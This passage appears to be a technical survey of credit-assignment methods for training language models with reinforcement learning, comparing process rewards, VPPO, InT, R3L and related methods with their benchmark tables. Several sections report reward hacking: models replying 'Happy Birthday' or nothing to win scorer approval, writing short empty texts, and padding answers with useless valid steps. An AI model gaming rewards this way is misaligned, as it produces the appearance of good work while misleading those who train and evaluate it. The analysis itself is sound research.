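DeepSeek tried process reward models early in its work on R1 and, in January 2025, listed them among its unsuccessful attempts. *DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons. First, a single step is hard to define in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to judge whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may be unreliable and human labeling doesn't scale. Third, the model being trained learns to write whatever the reward model rates highly (reward hacking), and retraining the reward model takes more computation. DeepSeek did find the scores useful for picking the best of several finished answers, and said its failure did not show that the approach can't work.

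Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, traced much of the hacking to the way reinforcement learning adds up rewards. A step normally gets credit for its own score plus all the scores after it. In one of their training examples, the first three of nine steps plan the solution and the other six carry it out:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
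| Score | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.90 | −0.53 | 0.70 | −0.70 | −0.22 | −0.32 |
| Credit as a sum | 2.54 | 1.57 | 0.82 | −0.17 | −1.07 | −0.54 | −1.24 | −0.54 | −0.32 |
| Credit as a minimum | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.70 | 0 | 0 |

With the sum, the planning steps become much more likely and every step of the solution becomes less likely, even the well-scored fourth. The model learns to plan without solving anything. Cheng and colleagues' method, PURE, values an attempt by its worst step. That step and all the steps before it get the worst score as their credit, and later steps get no credit. In training, PURE uses a smoothed minimum, which gives similar numbers. In a failed attempt, it therefore penalizes the steps before the worst one as much as the worst one itself, even if they are valid, much as trajectory-level credit does.

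Training was more stable with the minimum of the step scores than with their sum. With the sum, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model collapsed at training step 25. With the minimum, the model matched the results of training on checked answers in about 30% as many training steps. But every run that relied on step scores alone eventually led to reward hacking, in one case at training step 270. The model had learned to reply "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or to write nothing, because the scorer rated these replies highly.

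Cheng and colleagues then added an ordinary outcome reward on a tenth of the problems. The average over five benchmarks rose from 49.3% to 53.3%, but all of that gain came from one small benchmark, where accuracy rose from 60% to 82.5%. The average over the other four fell by 0.6 points.

Using the lowest step score as the reward has not solved the problem. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on AIME problems with process rewards only. The scores rose above 0.9 while accuracy stayed below 4%, and they attribute 43% of the rise in reward to style. A model this small would solve few AIME problems in any case, so the high scores are more notable than the low accuracy. One of their scorers was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the reward was the lowest score it gave any step. Training against it produced very short texts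 that avoided errors by saying little of substance.

### Rewarding the steps before the error

VPPO, for which Liu and colleagues counted the valid prefixes in failed attempts, gives that same Qwen scorer a narrower job. No one can say whether 0.6 is the right score for a step, but the first wrong step has a definite position that people can label, so benchmarks can measure how often a scorer finds it. VPPO consults the scorer only when the final answer is wrong, and uses only the position of the first error. The reward for token t is

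$$r_t=\begin{cases}1 & \text{at the last token of a correct answer}\\ \alpha & \text{at the last token of the rewarded prefix of a wrong answer}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The rewarded prefix is all or part of the valid prefix, and α is between 0 and 1. Each token's return R is the sum of the rewards from that token onward. It is 1 throughout a correct answer, α in the rewarded prefix of a wrong one, and 0 in the rest. The advantage is this return minus a group average:

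$$\hat A_{i,t}=R_{i,t}-\frac1G\sum_{j=1}^{G}\bar R_j$$

Here R̄ is the average return over the tokens of an answer. For a wrong answer, it equals α times the share of the answer's tokens in the rewarded prefix. Liu and colleagues do not divide by the standard deviation, because it can be tiny here and dividing by it would inflate the advantages. An optional floor replaces any negative advantage in a rewarded prefix with zero.

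In the baker's problem, A and C reach the right total, B slips in its last line and D in its first. With lines of equal length, α = 0.5 and the whole valid prefix rewarded, the average returns are 1, 0.375, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.59. GRPO appears here without its standard deviation, for a fair comparison:

| Text | GRPO | VPPO | VPPO with the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C, all lines | +0.50 | +0.41 | +0.41 |
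| B, three valid lines | −0.50 | −0.09 | 0 |
| B, last line | −0.50 | −0.59 | −0.59 |
| D, all lines | −0.50 | −0.59 | −0.59 |

Without the floor, B's valid lines still get a small penalty because better answers contribute more than half of the group's average return. If all four answers were wrong and only B had a valid prefix, the mean would be 0.09. B's three valid lines would then get +0.41 and all other lines would get −0.09. GRPO would get no training signal from this group.

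The table also shows two weaknesses. C's false arithmetic keeps its positive advantage because the scorer never checks answers that end correctly. D gets a penalty on three lines that follow correctly from its one mistake. *CAPO* (2025) describes an alternative for cases like D, in which a language model lists all the wrong steps in one pass and the update suppresses only those.

VPPO changes the average update as well as its noise. If a valid prefix has value V, its tokens have an expected return of V + α(1 − V), while a prefix that already contains an error has an expected return of V. Suppose the two openings in the earlier example, which succeed 60% and 20% of the time, are both valid. At α = 0.5 their expected returns are 0.8 and 0.6, so the difference between them halves. The random variation also halves, because a failure now lowers the return by 0.5 instead of 1. VPPO therefore adds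 a preference for valid steps over invalid ones, but makes it no easier to tell which of two valid openings is better.

### Results with VPPO

Liu and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on about 8,000 competition problems, with eight answers per problem, a limit of 4,096 tokens and α = 0.5. Two were base models, which had only learned to predict text, and the third had also learned to follow instructions. Running the scorer made each training step about 1.1 times as long. Besides GRPO, they compared VPPO with two methods that use step scores but still give each answer a single number. "Mixed" combines the average step score with correctness. "RTS" gives a wrong answer a higher reward if more of its steps come before the first error. The table shows average accuracy in percent over eight mathematics benchmarks, with 16 answers per question:

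| Training | 4B base | 8B base | 4B instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 | 16.8 | 37.1 |
| GRPO | 33.7 | 36.6 | 42.9 |
| GRPO without standard deviation | 34.0 | 37.0 | 43.3 |
| Mixed | 31.8 | 35.2 | 39.8 |
| RTS | 32.4 | 35.0 | 43.1 |
| VPPO | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.8 |

VPPO also drops the standard deviation, so it should be compared with the third row, over which it gains 1.4, 1.0 and 1.5 points. Most of the gain for the 8-billion-parameter model comes from one competition, where VPPO scored 12.9% and GRPO 6.7%. Over the other seven benchmarks, their averages differ by 0.3 points. The tables don't show how much scores vary between repeated runs.

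RTS is a weaker baseline than it looks. With the settings Liu and colleagues list, a wrong answer's reward never exceeds 0.00005, so RTS is practically the same as GRPO in any group with a right answer. It differs only when all the answers are wrong, because dividing by the standard deviation then magnifies the tiny differences between their rewards.

The floor is the most direct test of whether valid prefixes should ever get a negative advantage. It raised the instruction-tuned model's average from 44.0% to 44.8%, but lowered the base models' averages by 0.7 and 0.8 points. The table shows whichever setting scored better for each model on these same benchmarks. Liu and colleagues suggest that an instruction-tuned model writes better prefixes, which should be protected more. The base models' results fit the theory, in which even a valid prefix should get a negative advantage if other beginnings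 do better.

VPPO also did well when the model had many attempts. These figures are the percentages of AIME 2024 and 2025 problems that each model solved in one attempt and at least once in 128:

| Training | 4B base, 1 / 128 | 8B base, 1 / 128 | 4B instruction-tuned, 1 / 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 / 47.0 | 4.4 / 48.6 | 18.6 / 64.1 |
| GRPO | 15.4 / 49.9 | 19.1 / 53.3 | 28.1 / 68.1 |
| PassK | 12.2 / 54.6 | 18.8 / 56.7 | 25.4 / 68.8 |
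| VPPO | 17.4 / 53.4 | 20.5 / 59.9 | 29.5 / 70.6 |

PassK is designed to maximize success over several attempts. VPPO roughly matched it at 128 attempts and beat it at one. With the instruction-tuned model, however, VPPO was slightly behind GRPO at 8 and 16 attempts. VPPO may keep more variety because, with α at 0.5, it pushes only half as hard towards whichever valid approach is currently more successful.

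Accuracy barely changed when Liu and colleagues set α to 0.3 or 0.7 instead of 0.5. At 0.9, the 4-billion-parameter base model's accuracy fell to 33.0%, below GRPO's. Dividing by the standard deviation lowered VPPO's average on all three models. VPPO adds both milder treatment of valid prefixes in mixed groups and a signal from groups in which every answer is wrong, and none of these tests separates the two effects. A run that skipped the all-wrong groups would show how much the milder treatment contributes.

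### The exponential speed-up

Liu and colleagues also prove that rewarding prefixes can save an exponential number of samples. In their model, a solution consists of H steps with two options at each, and only one of the 2ᴴ paths is right. The learner starts by choosing at random and stops when it succeeds with probability 1 − ε. With learning rate η, the expected number of samples is

$$\text{outcome reward: at least }\Omega\!\left(\frac{2^H}{\eta H}\right)\qquad \text{VPPO: at most }O\!\left(\frac{H}{\eta\alpha}\log\frac{H}{\epsilon}\right)$$

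With only an outcome reward, the learner gets no signal until an attempt happens to get every step right, which has a chance of about one in a million for 20 steps. With VPPO, half of all attempts take the right first step at first and get a reward for it. Once the learner takes that step reliably, half of the attempts take the right second step, and so on. The number of samples VPPO needs therefore grows in proportion to the number of steps, apart from a logarithmic factor.

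The gap depends on the learner starting with random choices. A model that got each of 20 steps right 95% of the time would find the whole path in 36% of its attempts, and an outcome reward would work well for it. The proof also assumes a judge that never errs, so it compares a learner that knows how far along the path it got with one that does not. Most importantly, the only valid steps in the tree are those on the path to the answer, so the learner cannot earn the reward with steps that are correct but pointless.

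### Safe but useless steps

Real solutions can include "safe" steps that don't bring the answer closer. Zhang describes how such steps can raise the total when process rewards are summed, and VPPO has a version of the same problem. Suppose a solution depends on one calculation that the model gets right 30% of the time. If the model starts with the calculation, the tokens of that step average a return of 0.3. If it first restates the question as a separate step, the tokens of the restatement also receive 0.5 when the calculation fails, so they average 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. Training therefore favors the restatement, even though it doesn't change the chance of success.

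When Liu and colleagues rewarded the whole valid prefix, the number of steps per answer rose steeply during training. On one short algebra problem, the resulting model took 26 steps, of which the first only repeated the given functions and the last stated the answer. Splitting a large step that contains an error also increases the reward, because the part before the error then counts as valid.

Liu and colleagues address this by withholding reward from the end of the valid prefix, over a stretch as long as the question. In the example, a restatement shorter than the question would then earn nothing in a failed attempt, and its average return would fall back to 0.3. With this change, the model solved the same algebra problem in four steps. However, padding longer than the question still earns reward, and the tokens in the unrewarded stretch get the same negative advantage as the error, even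 though they are valid. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the length empirically and that it may not suit other tasks.

Shortening the valid prefix accounts for most of VPPO's advantage. For the 4-billion-parameter base model, GRPO without the standard deviation reached 34.0%, VPPO with the whole valid prefix reached 34.4%, and VPPO with the shortened prefix reached 35.4%. Cutting a fixed 200 tokens instead gave 34.9%, and cutting a tenth of the answer's length gave 34.5%.

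Two other features limit what a model can gain from empty text. A wrong answer in which the scorer finds no error, such as "Happy Birthday", gets no reward. A correct answer always earns more than the best wrong one if α is below 1. Neither feature stops a model from writing many harmless steps before a mistake it was going to make anyway. The poor result at α = 0.9 may be a sign of this, since a failed attempt with a valid beginning then earned nearly as much as a success.

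### Replacing the wrong step

VPPO makes the wrong step less likely, but it doesn't show the model a better one. *InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) has the model write the better step itself. The model receives a problem, its own failed attempt and a reference solution. It checks the attempt against the solution, identifies the first wrong step and writes one step to replace it. This is easier than solving the problem because the model only has to compare two texts. The replacement is usually shorter than 200 tokens, while the attempts average nearly 7,000. Yang and colleagues discard any replacement that gives away the final answer.

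They tested the corrections on 334 hard problems that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had failed to solve in 128 attempts each. The model continued from various starting points:

| Starting point | Success rate | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 0.10% | 40 |
| Valid prefix | 0.07% | 31 |
| Valid prefix and original wrong step | 0.07% | 29 |
| Valid prefix and correction, written without the reference | 0.17% | 47 |
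| Valid prefix and correction, written with the reference | 1.56% | 80 |

The first two rows make the comparison missing from VPPO's test of continuations on AIME. On these problems, the model did no better from its valid prefix than from the beginning. Successes were too rare for the small gap between the rows to mean much, but a large benefit would have been visible. Rewarding these prefixes would therefore have reinforced beginnings that gave the model no better chance of success than starting over. VPPO's own problems were easier, and its prefixes may have helped more.

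Corrections written with the reference solution led to success nine times as often as those written without it. Removing the final answer does not remove a key idea that the model might never have found. The success rate also depends on which model writes the correction, and it rose to 2.87% with corrections from a 30-billion-parameter model.

For training, Yang and colleagues collected about 4,500 hard problems and kept the 1,076 for which at least one of 32 continuations from the correction succeeded. InT fine-tunes the model to imitate the valid prefix and the corrected step but not the suffix (the rest of the successful attempt), which is the reverse of a suffix-only update. In a test on 235 problems, the fine-tuned model solved 202 at least once, compared with 162 when it imitated the correction without the prefix, and 111 when it also imitated the suffix. Yang and colleagues argue that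 a correction helps only if the model writes the prefix it belongs to, and that copying whole solutions narrows what the model will explore later.

After fine-tuning, the model goes through 400 steps of ordinary GRPO with trajectory-level credit. InT therefore changes where reinforcement learning starts, not how it assigns credit. The table gives average scores in percent on four olympiad-level test sets, two of which count a problem as solved if any of eight attempts succeeds, and accuracy on the training problems:

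| Training | Test sets | Training problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1 | 5.5 |
| GRPO | 32.0 | 13.5 |
| GRPO with hints from solutions | 29.9 | 23.1 |
| Imitating reference solutions, then GRPO | 21.2 | 19.1 |
| Imitating the model's own rewritten solutions, then GRPO | 28.7 | 23.2 |
| InT, then GRPO | 34.9 | 28.8 |

InT beats plain GRPO by 3.0 points on the test sets. Yang and colleagues report a lead of 5.5 points because their average includes the training problems. Their most prominent result is a rise of nearly 14 points over the untrained model on 40 hand-picked problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad. GRPO alone raised the score by about 12 points.

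The low score after imitating reference solutions shows that access to solutions is not enough. The untrained model gave the reference solutions a low probability, and learning them made its later outputs more random. InT's training texts are mostly the model's own words, so they disturb it less. But the method works only for problems with a reference solution. Yang and colleagues had Google's Gemini write some of these solutions, so the training did not rely entirely on the small model's own abilities.

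The InT paper does not compare InT with a process reward model, on the grounds that no good one existed for Qwen3 models and training one is expensive. VPPO uses an existing scorer with Qwen3 models, so the comparison was possible.

### Reward it, leave it alone or imitate it

For answer B, SRPO would leave the three valid lines alone and compare new endings. This does not teach the model to prefer correct but unpromising beginnings, but the model learns nothing from the new endings if they all fail.

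VPPO needs no new endings and can always use B for training, but it assumes that a correct opening is a promising one. This is reasonable for the baker's three lines, which leave only a subtraction to do. But VPPO would also make a correct choice of coordinates more likely, relative to any opening with an error in it, even if that choice leads to unmanageable algebra. The scorer can't distinguish the two cases because it checks only whether the steps are right.

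InT would train the model to imitate the three lines followed by "144 − 37 = 107", which pushes the model toward those lines more strongly than the other two methods do. Unlike VPPO, InT keeps a beginning only if the model has succeeded at least once after the correction. One success in 32 is a low bar, and it shows that the corrected prefix can work, but not that it is better than another approach. But on problems that a model never solves, even this low bar excludes many valid beginnings that don't lead to a correct answer. About three quarters of the roughly 4,500 hard problems that Yang and colleagues collected did not pass.

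## Experiments that retry after the model diagnoses its failure

SRPO asks a model for the number of its first wrong step, then samples new endings without giving it any more information. A model can also explain in words what went wrong and read that explanation while it tries again. R3L combines these guided retries with a suffix-only update, and its ablation measures how much masking the prefix adds.

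### From a failed attempt to a training example

With the usual budget of eight attempts per task, R3L works as follows:

1. The model makes four ordinary attempts.
2. It reads each attempt, along with the environment's messages, and writes a report. The report classifies the attempt as a success, an inefficient success or a failure, explains the cause of any problem, suggests an improvement, and names the earliest turn at which the problem appeared.
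3. Unless the report says "success", the software returns the environment and the conversation to that turn. The model continues from there with the whole report in view.
4. The software deletes the report from the training text. This leaves the original beginning and the new ending, as if the model had written both unaided.
5. The ordinary attempts and the retries form one group with a shared mean reward, and the model trains on all of them. A mask removes the turns before the named one from both the failed attempt and its retry.

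R3L amplifies positive advantages. When a retry scores higher than the original attempt, R3L also trains the model by imitation to write the diagnostic report and follow it. This is meant to maintain the model's skill at diagnosis.

When the model judges an attempt successful, it doesn't retry, so the update presumably covers the whole attempt. Successes then reinforce the beginnings of attempts, but failures that went wrong later don't penalize them. R3L therefore teaches the model how to begin, but mostly from successes. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, training on right answers alone reduced variety.

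Mathematics problems have no environment messages, so Shi and colleagues generate the guidance by comparing the attempt with the reference answer. The guidance indicates the type of error without revealing the answer. GRPO uses the reference answer only for scoring, so part of R3L's gain in mathematics may come from the extra information. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, access to a reference solution made corrections far more successful.

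### A lost keychain

One published example comes from ALFWorld, a text-only simulation of household tasks. The model has 25 turns to find a keychain and put it in a dresser. It looks at the dresser, a coffee table, a side table, a sofa, the dresser again, a garbage can and armchair 1. It then keeps returning to the same places until it runs out of turns, without checking armchair 2, where the keychain is.

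In its report, the model attributes the failure to aimless wandering, recommends a systematic search, and notes that it never visited armchair 2. It identifies turn 0 as the start of the problem. In the retry, the model checks armchair 1, a cabinet, the dresser and then armchair 2, and finishes on its eighth turn. With the report deleted, the training text shows the model finding the keychain in the fourth place it looks. The model could learn from this to keep trying new places, which is useful in any house, or it could learn an unhelpful preference for armchair 2.

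The report names turn 0, so the two attempts share no prefix and the mask removes nothing. The penalty therefore covers the whole failed attempt, including the first visits to the coffee table and sofa, which were reasonable places to look. If the report had named turn 7, after which the model visited nowhere new, the mask would have excluded the first seven turns from the penalty, and the retry could have gone straight to armchair 2.

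The mask is even less suited to mathematics, where a turn is a whole submitted answer and the model gets up to three. In another published example, the model has to count the integers from 1 to 120 that are divisible by 3 or 5 but not both. It answers 56, then 40, then 8. During the second answer it correctly calculates 56 − 8 = 48, but then rejects the result. A mask on whole turns can't protect that one line. A right answer ends the task, so every turn before the named one is an answer that the checker has already rejected, and the mask protects these wrong answers rather than the valid steps before an error. The average named turn was 0.4 to 0.6, counting from 0, so roughly half of the retries or more started from the beginning.

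### Why deleting the guidance makes the retry off-policy

The model chose the retry's actions with the report in its context, but the update treats them as actions it chose without the report. The retry is therefore off-policy data. The usual correction multiplies the update on each action by the importance ratio, which is the action's probability without the report divided by its probability with it. Suppose the report raises the chance of visiting armchair 2 next from 2% to 60%. The ratio is 0.02/0.60, so the correction shrinks the update on this action to a thirtieth. This gives the right average for the unguided model, which would rarely choose the action, but the model then learns little from what it discovered in the retry. If the report discourages a habitual action and the guided model takes it anyway, the ratio can be far above 1.

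Shi and colleagues drop the ratios because they consider them unreliable when the two distributions differ this much. Training then reinforces a successful retry at full strength, however improbable it was without the report. This is closer to imitating a better-informed player than to following the policy gradient, and the update is no longer guaranteed to be right on average. Two 2026 papers treat the training more openly as imitation. *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* trains the model to reproduce its successful second attempts without the reflection that guided them. *Counterfactual Distillation* returns to the faulty step and distills the corrected action into the model.

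R3L also trains on failed retries, with negative advantages. Only its additional imitation training is limited to verified successes, though Shi and colleagues argue that training is stable without ratios because the model learns from such successes.

R3L drops the KL penalty on the grounds that amplification already prevents the model's output from becoming too random. This also removes the need to run a reference model. However, the penalty also limits drift from the reference, which can happen even while the model remains confident. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-GRPO*, drop the penalty because it would hold the model back from learning unfamiliar corrections. Neither omission seems essential. Terzolo, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks*, reuse R3L's guided retries and mask, but keep a clipped ratio and a KL penalty and leave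 out the amplification. Their method, which also divides each reward among subtasks, clearly beat GRPO on two of four tasks.

### Results against other methods

Shi and colleagues compared R3L with GRPO, Critique-GRPO and GSPO, a variant of GRPO that uses one importance ratio per answer instead of one per token. The agent tasks were ALFWorld, WebShop (a simulated online shop) and ScienceWorld (a simulated laboratory). For mathematics, the models trained on the large problem collection released with DAPO. GSM8K is a set of grade-school problems, and MATH500 contains harder ones. The table shows the average reward, which is the success rate for ALFWorld and mathematics but includes partial credit for WebShop and ScienceWorld.

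| Model and training | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, none | – | – | – | 0.665 | 0.422 |
| GRPO | 0.720 | 0.614 | 0.366 | 0.474 | 0.368 |
| GSPO | 0.857 | 0.566 | 0.200 | 0.518 | 0.196 |
| Critique-GRPO | 0.914 | 0.613 | 0.314 | 0.798 | 0.404 |
| R3L | 0.928 | 0.663 | 0.385 | 0.721 | 0.424 |
| Qwen 7B, none | – | – | – | 0.853 | 0.612 |
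| GRPO | 0.933 | 0.709 | 0.378 | 0.846 | 0.572 |
| GSPO | 0.895 | 0.720 | 0.363 | 0.866 | 0.548 |
| Critique-GRPO | 0.921 | 0.714 | 0.388 | 0.678 | 0.522 |
| R3L | 0.948 | 0.757 | 0.403 | 0.897 | 0.658 |
| Llama 3B, none | – | – | – | 0.736 | 0.380 |
| GRPO | 0.521 | 0.520 | 0.076 | 0.664 | 0.398 |
| GSPO | 0.285 | 0.497 | 0.082 | 0.574 | 0.308 |
| Critique-GRPO | 0.321 | 0.549 | 0.071 | 0.662 | 0.426 |
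| R3L | 0.495 | 0.569 | 0.123 | 0.688 | 0.408 |

R3L has the best score in most columns for the two Qwen models. Shi and colleagues report the largest improvement, 52% over GRPO, on GSM8K with the 1.5-billion-parameter model. But GRPO had lowered this model's GSM8K score from 0.665 to 0.474, and R3L raised it by only 0.056. When the model trained on GSM8K problems instead, GRPO reached 0.814 and R3L 0.867, an improvement of 6.5%. GRPO's low score also depended on how often the trainer refreshed the copy of the model that writes the attempts. With a refresh every 20 updates instead of every update, GRPO scored 0.712 and R3L 0.753.

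The gains are weaker with Llama. R3L came first on five of nine benchmarks but fell behind GRPO on ALFWorld and behind Critique-GRPO on MATH500. On GSM8K it scored highest among the trained models but below the untrained model. One likely reason for the ALFWorld result is that Llama made poor use of its diagnoses there. Only 12.8% of its retries improved on the original attempt, compared with 64.7% for the smaller Qwen model.

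### What each part contributes

Shi and colleagues removed one part of R3L at a time to isolate its effect, using the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Removing reflection also removes the mask, because the mask depends on the turn that reflection names.

| Version | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full R3L | 0.928 | 0.663 | 0.385 | 0.721 | 0.424 |
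| No mask | 0.914 | 0.649 | 0.378 | 0.706 | 0.410 |
| No amplification | 0.881 | 0.646 | 0.373 | 0.685 | 0.391 |
| No reflection, retries or mask | 0.894 | 0.628 | 0.371 | 0.562 | 0.389 |
| GRPO | 0.720 | 0.614 | 0.366 | 0.474 | 0.368 |

The mask contributes least on every benchmark in the table. On ALFWorld, it accounts for 0.014 (two of the 140 test tasks) of the 0.208 lead over GRPO. On GSM8K, removing the mask lowers the score by 0.015, while removing reflection lowers it by 0.159.

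The mask's effect also doesn't increase with the amount of text it protects. During training, the average named turn rose from about 2 to over 6 on ALFWorld and from about 2 to over 12 on ScienceWorld, while on WebShop it settled at around 1. ScienceWorld gained 0.007, half as much as the other two, though it should have gained most if the main benefit came from protecting valid beginnings.

Differences this small are hard to distinguish from chance, because scores vary by much more between Shi and colleagues' tables. For the same model and group size, R3L scores 0.385 on ScienceWorld in the main table and 0.482 in a table on group size. On ALFWorld, GRPO scores 0.720 in one table and 0.780 in the other, while Critique-GRPO scores 0.914 and 0.854. In another table, GRPO with amplification and no retries scores 0.807 on ALFWorld, while the ablation without reflection, which is nearly the same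 method, scores 0.894. That gap is six times the mask's effect. Leaving out the KL penalty and the ratios may account for some of it, in which case they matter more than the mask; otherwise, two similar runs can differ by that much.

The drops are small but consistent, so the mask may well help a little. But most of R3L's advantage comes from its other components. Guided retries matter most on GSM8K and WebShop, and amplification on ALFWorld.

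### How often the retries help

Averaged over training, these percentages of retries earned more than the original attempt:

| Model | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 64.7% | 23.7% | 13.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen 7B | 73.9% | 36.5% | 19.6% | 27.1% |
| Llama 3B | 12.8% | 31.6% | 9.2% | 10.3% |

Some retries would beat the failures they replaced even without a report. The percentages therefore measure how often R3L obtained better training examples, but not how much of the improvement came from the written guidance.

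Shi and colleagues also checked whether the model named the correct turn. They identified that turn automatically from subtask rewards in ScienceWorld, and used human judgment and labels from a DeepSeek model for ALFWorld and WebShop. Late in training, the 7-billion-parameter model was within one turn of the label in 76% of ALFWorld failures, up from 57% earlier. Its retries succeeded 85% of the time when its diagnosis was right and 43% when it was wrong. They conclude that accurate diagnosis causes retries to succeed, but, as with SRPO, part of the difference may come from easier errors. A proper test would restart the same failed attempt from both the correct turn and an incorrect one.

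The ScienceWorld figures are inconsistent. Averaged across right and wrong diagnoses, the smaller Qwen model's retries succeeded 34% of the time at training step 100 and 58% at step 400, according to the accuracy check. The share of retries that improved on the original attempt should be at least as high, but the table gives an average of 13.5%.

Retrying the same attempt more than once did not help. On ALFWorld, the smaller Qwen model scored 0.928 with one retry per attempt, 0.913 with two in sequence and 0.896 with four, all on the same budget. Shi and colleagues attribute the decline to less variety among the original attempts and to diagnoses that do not build on earlier ones.

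### The cost of a retry

A retry from the middle of an attempt generates only the new ending, and an attempt judged successful needs no retry at all. On ALFWorld, R3L reduced the text in each training example for the smaller Qwen model from about 44,000 tokens to 22,000. The time saved was smaller. These are the seconds per training step:

| Model and task | Rollouts, GRPO | Rollouts, R3L | Update, GRPO | Update, R3L |
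|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, ALFWorld | 406 | 372 | 88 | 104 |
| Qwen 1.5B, mathematics | 343 | 292 | 55 | 87 |
| Qwen 4B, ALFWorld | 714 | 670 | 189 | 209 |
| Qwen 4B, mathematics | 1,148 | 774 | 121 | 226 |

R3L's updates take longer because of the additional imitation training, but its total time for rollouts and updates is still 3% to 4% shorter in the first three settings and 21% shorter in the last. Shi and colleagues attribute the shorter rollout times in mathematics to running no reference model, which GRPO could also do without if it dropped its KL penalty.

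Terzolo and colleagues found that diagnosis and retries can also make training much slower. Their training steps took 2.4 times as long as GRPO's in a small grid world and 2.3 times as long on questions that require a search tool. Steps were faster only on ScienceWorld, by 11%. Attempts there are long, and a retry generated just 22% as much text as an original attempt. But they made only six original attempts per task, compared with ten for GRPO, which explains much of the speedup.

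### Correcting the whole answer, or rewarding only the diagnosis

Critique-GRPO uses written feedback without locating a branch point. The model answers a question several times. If every answer is wrong, it receives a critique of each and writes complete new answers. The trainer adds some of these to the group, preferring correct ones, and gives every token of an answer the same advantage. Deleting the critique creates the same mismatch as in R3L. Zhang and colleagues reduce it by replacing the importance ratio with π/(π + γ), where π is the token's current probability without the critique. The R3L comparison sets γ to 0.1, so the weight on a token's log-probability gradient peaks when π is 10%. Unfamiliar tokens in a good correction therefore get more weight than tokens the model would almost certainly have written anyway.

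Detailed critiques helped much more than a verdict alone. An already trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen model failed all four attempts at 29% of its training questions. Given step-by-step critiques, it corrected at least one answer to 55% of these questions. When told only that its answers were wrong, it did so for 7%, and adding the correct final answer did not raise that figure.

Across eight benchmarks, GRPO averaged 41.2% and Critique-GRPO 47.1%. Removing the KL penalty raised the average by 1.5 points, adding corrections by 0.6, selecting better ones by 0.7, and reweighting unfamiliar tokens by 3.1. More than two thirds of that last gain came from one benchmark with 40 problems. Critique-GRPO had help from a stronger model, GPT-4o, which wrote the critiques, but a version in which an 8-billion-parameter model critiqued itself also beat GRPO. Unlike the published method, the version in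 the R3L comparison corrects every initial answer and keeps the KL penalty. Its rollout time, about twice R3L's on ALFWorld, therefore overstates the published method's rollout time.

*Reflect, Retry, Reward* (Bensal, Jamil and colleagues, 2025) trains the model only on the reflection in which it diagnoses its failure. After a failed attempt, the model writes this reflection and tries again from the beginning. If the second attempt succeeds, the reflection tokens receive the reward, and all other tokens have an advantage of zero. Shi and colleagues' "Reflect-GRPO" baseline is based on this work but trains on the corrected attempts.

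Models trained this way also became better at first attempts, even though the mask excluded those attempts from the update. In a task that requires combining given numbers to reach a target, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy rose from 6.0% to 34.9% on first attempts, and from 10.2% to 45.0% after a reflection and a second attempt. Bensal and colleagues suggest that better reflection improves reasoning in general. The reflection may also contain the corrected equation, in which case the reward teaches the model to solve the task directly. Bensal and colleagues compared the trained models only with untrained ones, so the gain over ordinary GRPO is unknown.

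### Giving the beginning credit for a successful retry

A successful retry provides evidence about the turns that came before it, but R3L's mask discards that evidence. PivoARL, the method in *Agent Reinforcement Learning via Pivotal-Aware Self-Feedback Retry* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026), uses it. As in R3L, the model identifies the turn where it went wrong and retries from there with written guidance. The turns before the error receive their own return plus a discounted share of the retry's return, while the faulty ending receives only its own.

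Suppose an attempt succeeds from prefix h with probability V, and a guided retry from the same prefix succeeds with probability V′. If the diagnosed error always comes after h and there is one retry, the prefix has an expected return of V + γ(1 − V)V′, where γ is the discount. VPPO's expected return has the same form, but with a fixed bonus α in place of γV′. PivoARL can therefore give valid beginnings different bonuses, such as a large one for the baker's three correct lines and a small one for a choice of coordinates from which the retries also fail. But V′ is the success rate with guidance, which the model won't have when it works alone.

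With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, PivoARL's first-attempt success rate was 89.8% on ALFWorld and 66.7% on WebShop, compared with 85.9% and 67.9% for GiGPO, the group-based method it builds on. First attempts give the fairest comparison because PivoARL's later attempts can start partway through a task. When the faulty ending also received credit from the retry's return, success within three attempts fell from 94.5% to 91.8% on ALFWorld and from 78.1% to 54.6% on the puzzle game Minesweeper. This supports withholding that credit from the faulty ending, but the ablation didn't test masking the valid prefix, so it doesn't show whether rewarding the prefix works better than leaving it out of the update.

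## Experiments that train only the beginning, or supply it

SRPO and R3L exclude the beginning of an attempt from the update and train on what follows. Other methods train only the beginning, on the grounds that early choices largely determine the result.

### How much an opening settles

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Well Begun, Half Done*, measured how the opening of an answer affects accuracy, using reasoning models that DeepSeek distilled from R1. For each problem they took four right and four wrong answers, kept the first 15% of each, and had the model continue each opening eight times. On AIME 2024, openings from wrong answers lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 27.5 points compared with starting from the problem alone. Openings from right answers raised accuracy by up to 20.2 points. Adding "wait" or "however" after a bad opening recovered at most 9.2 points.

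For a single question with success rate p, the gap between the two kinds of opening has an exact meaning:

$$\mathbb{E}[V\mid\text{right}]-\mathbb{E}[V\mid\text{wrong}]=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{p(1-p)}$$

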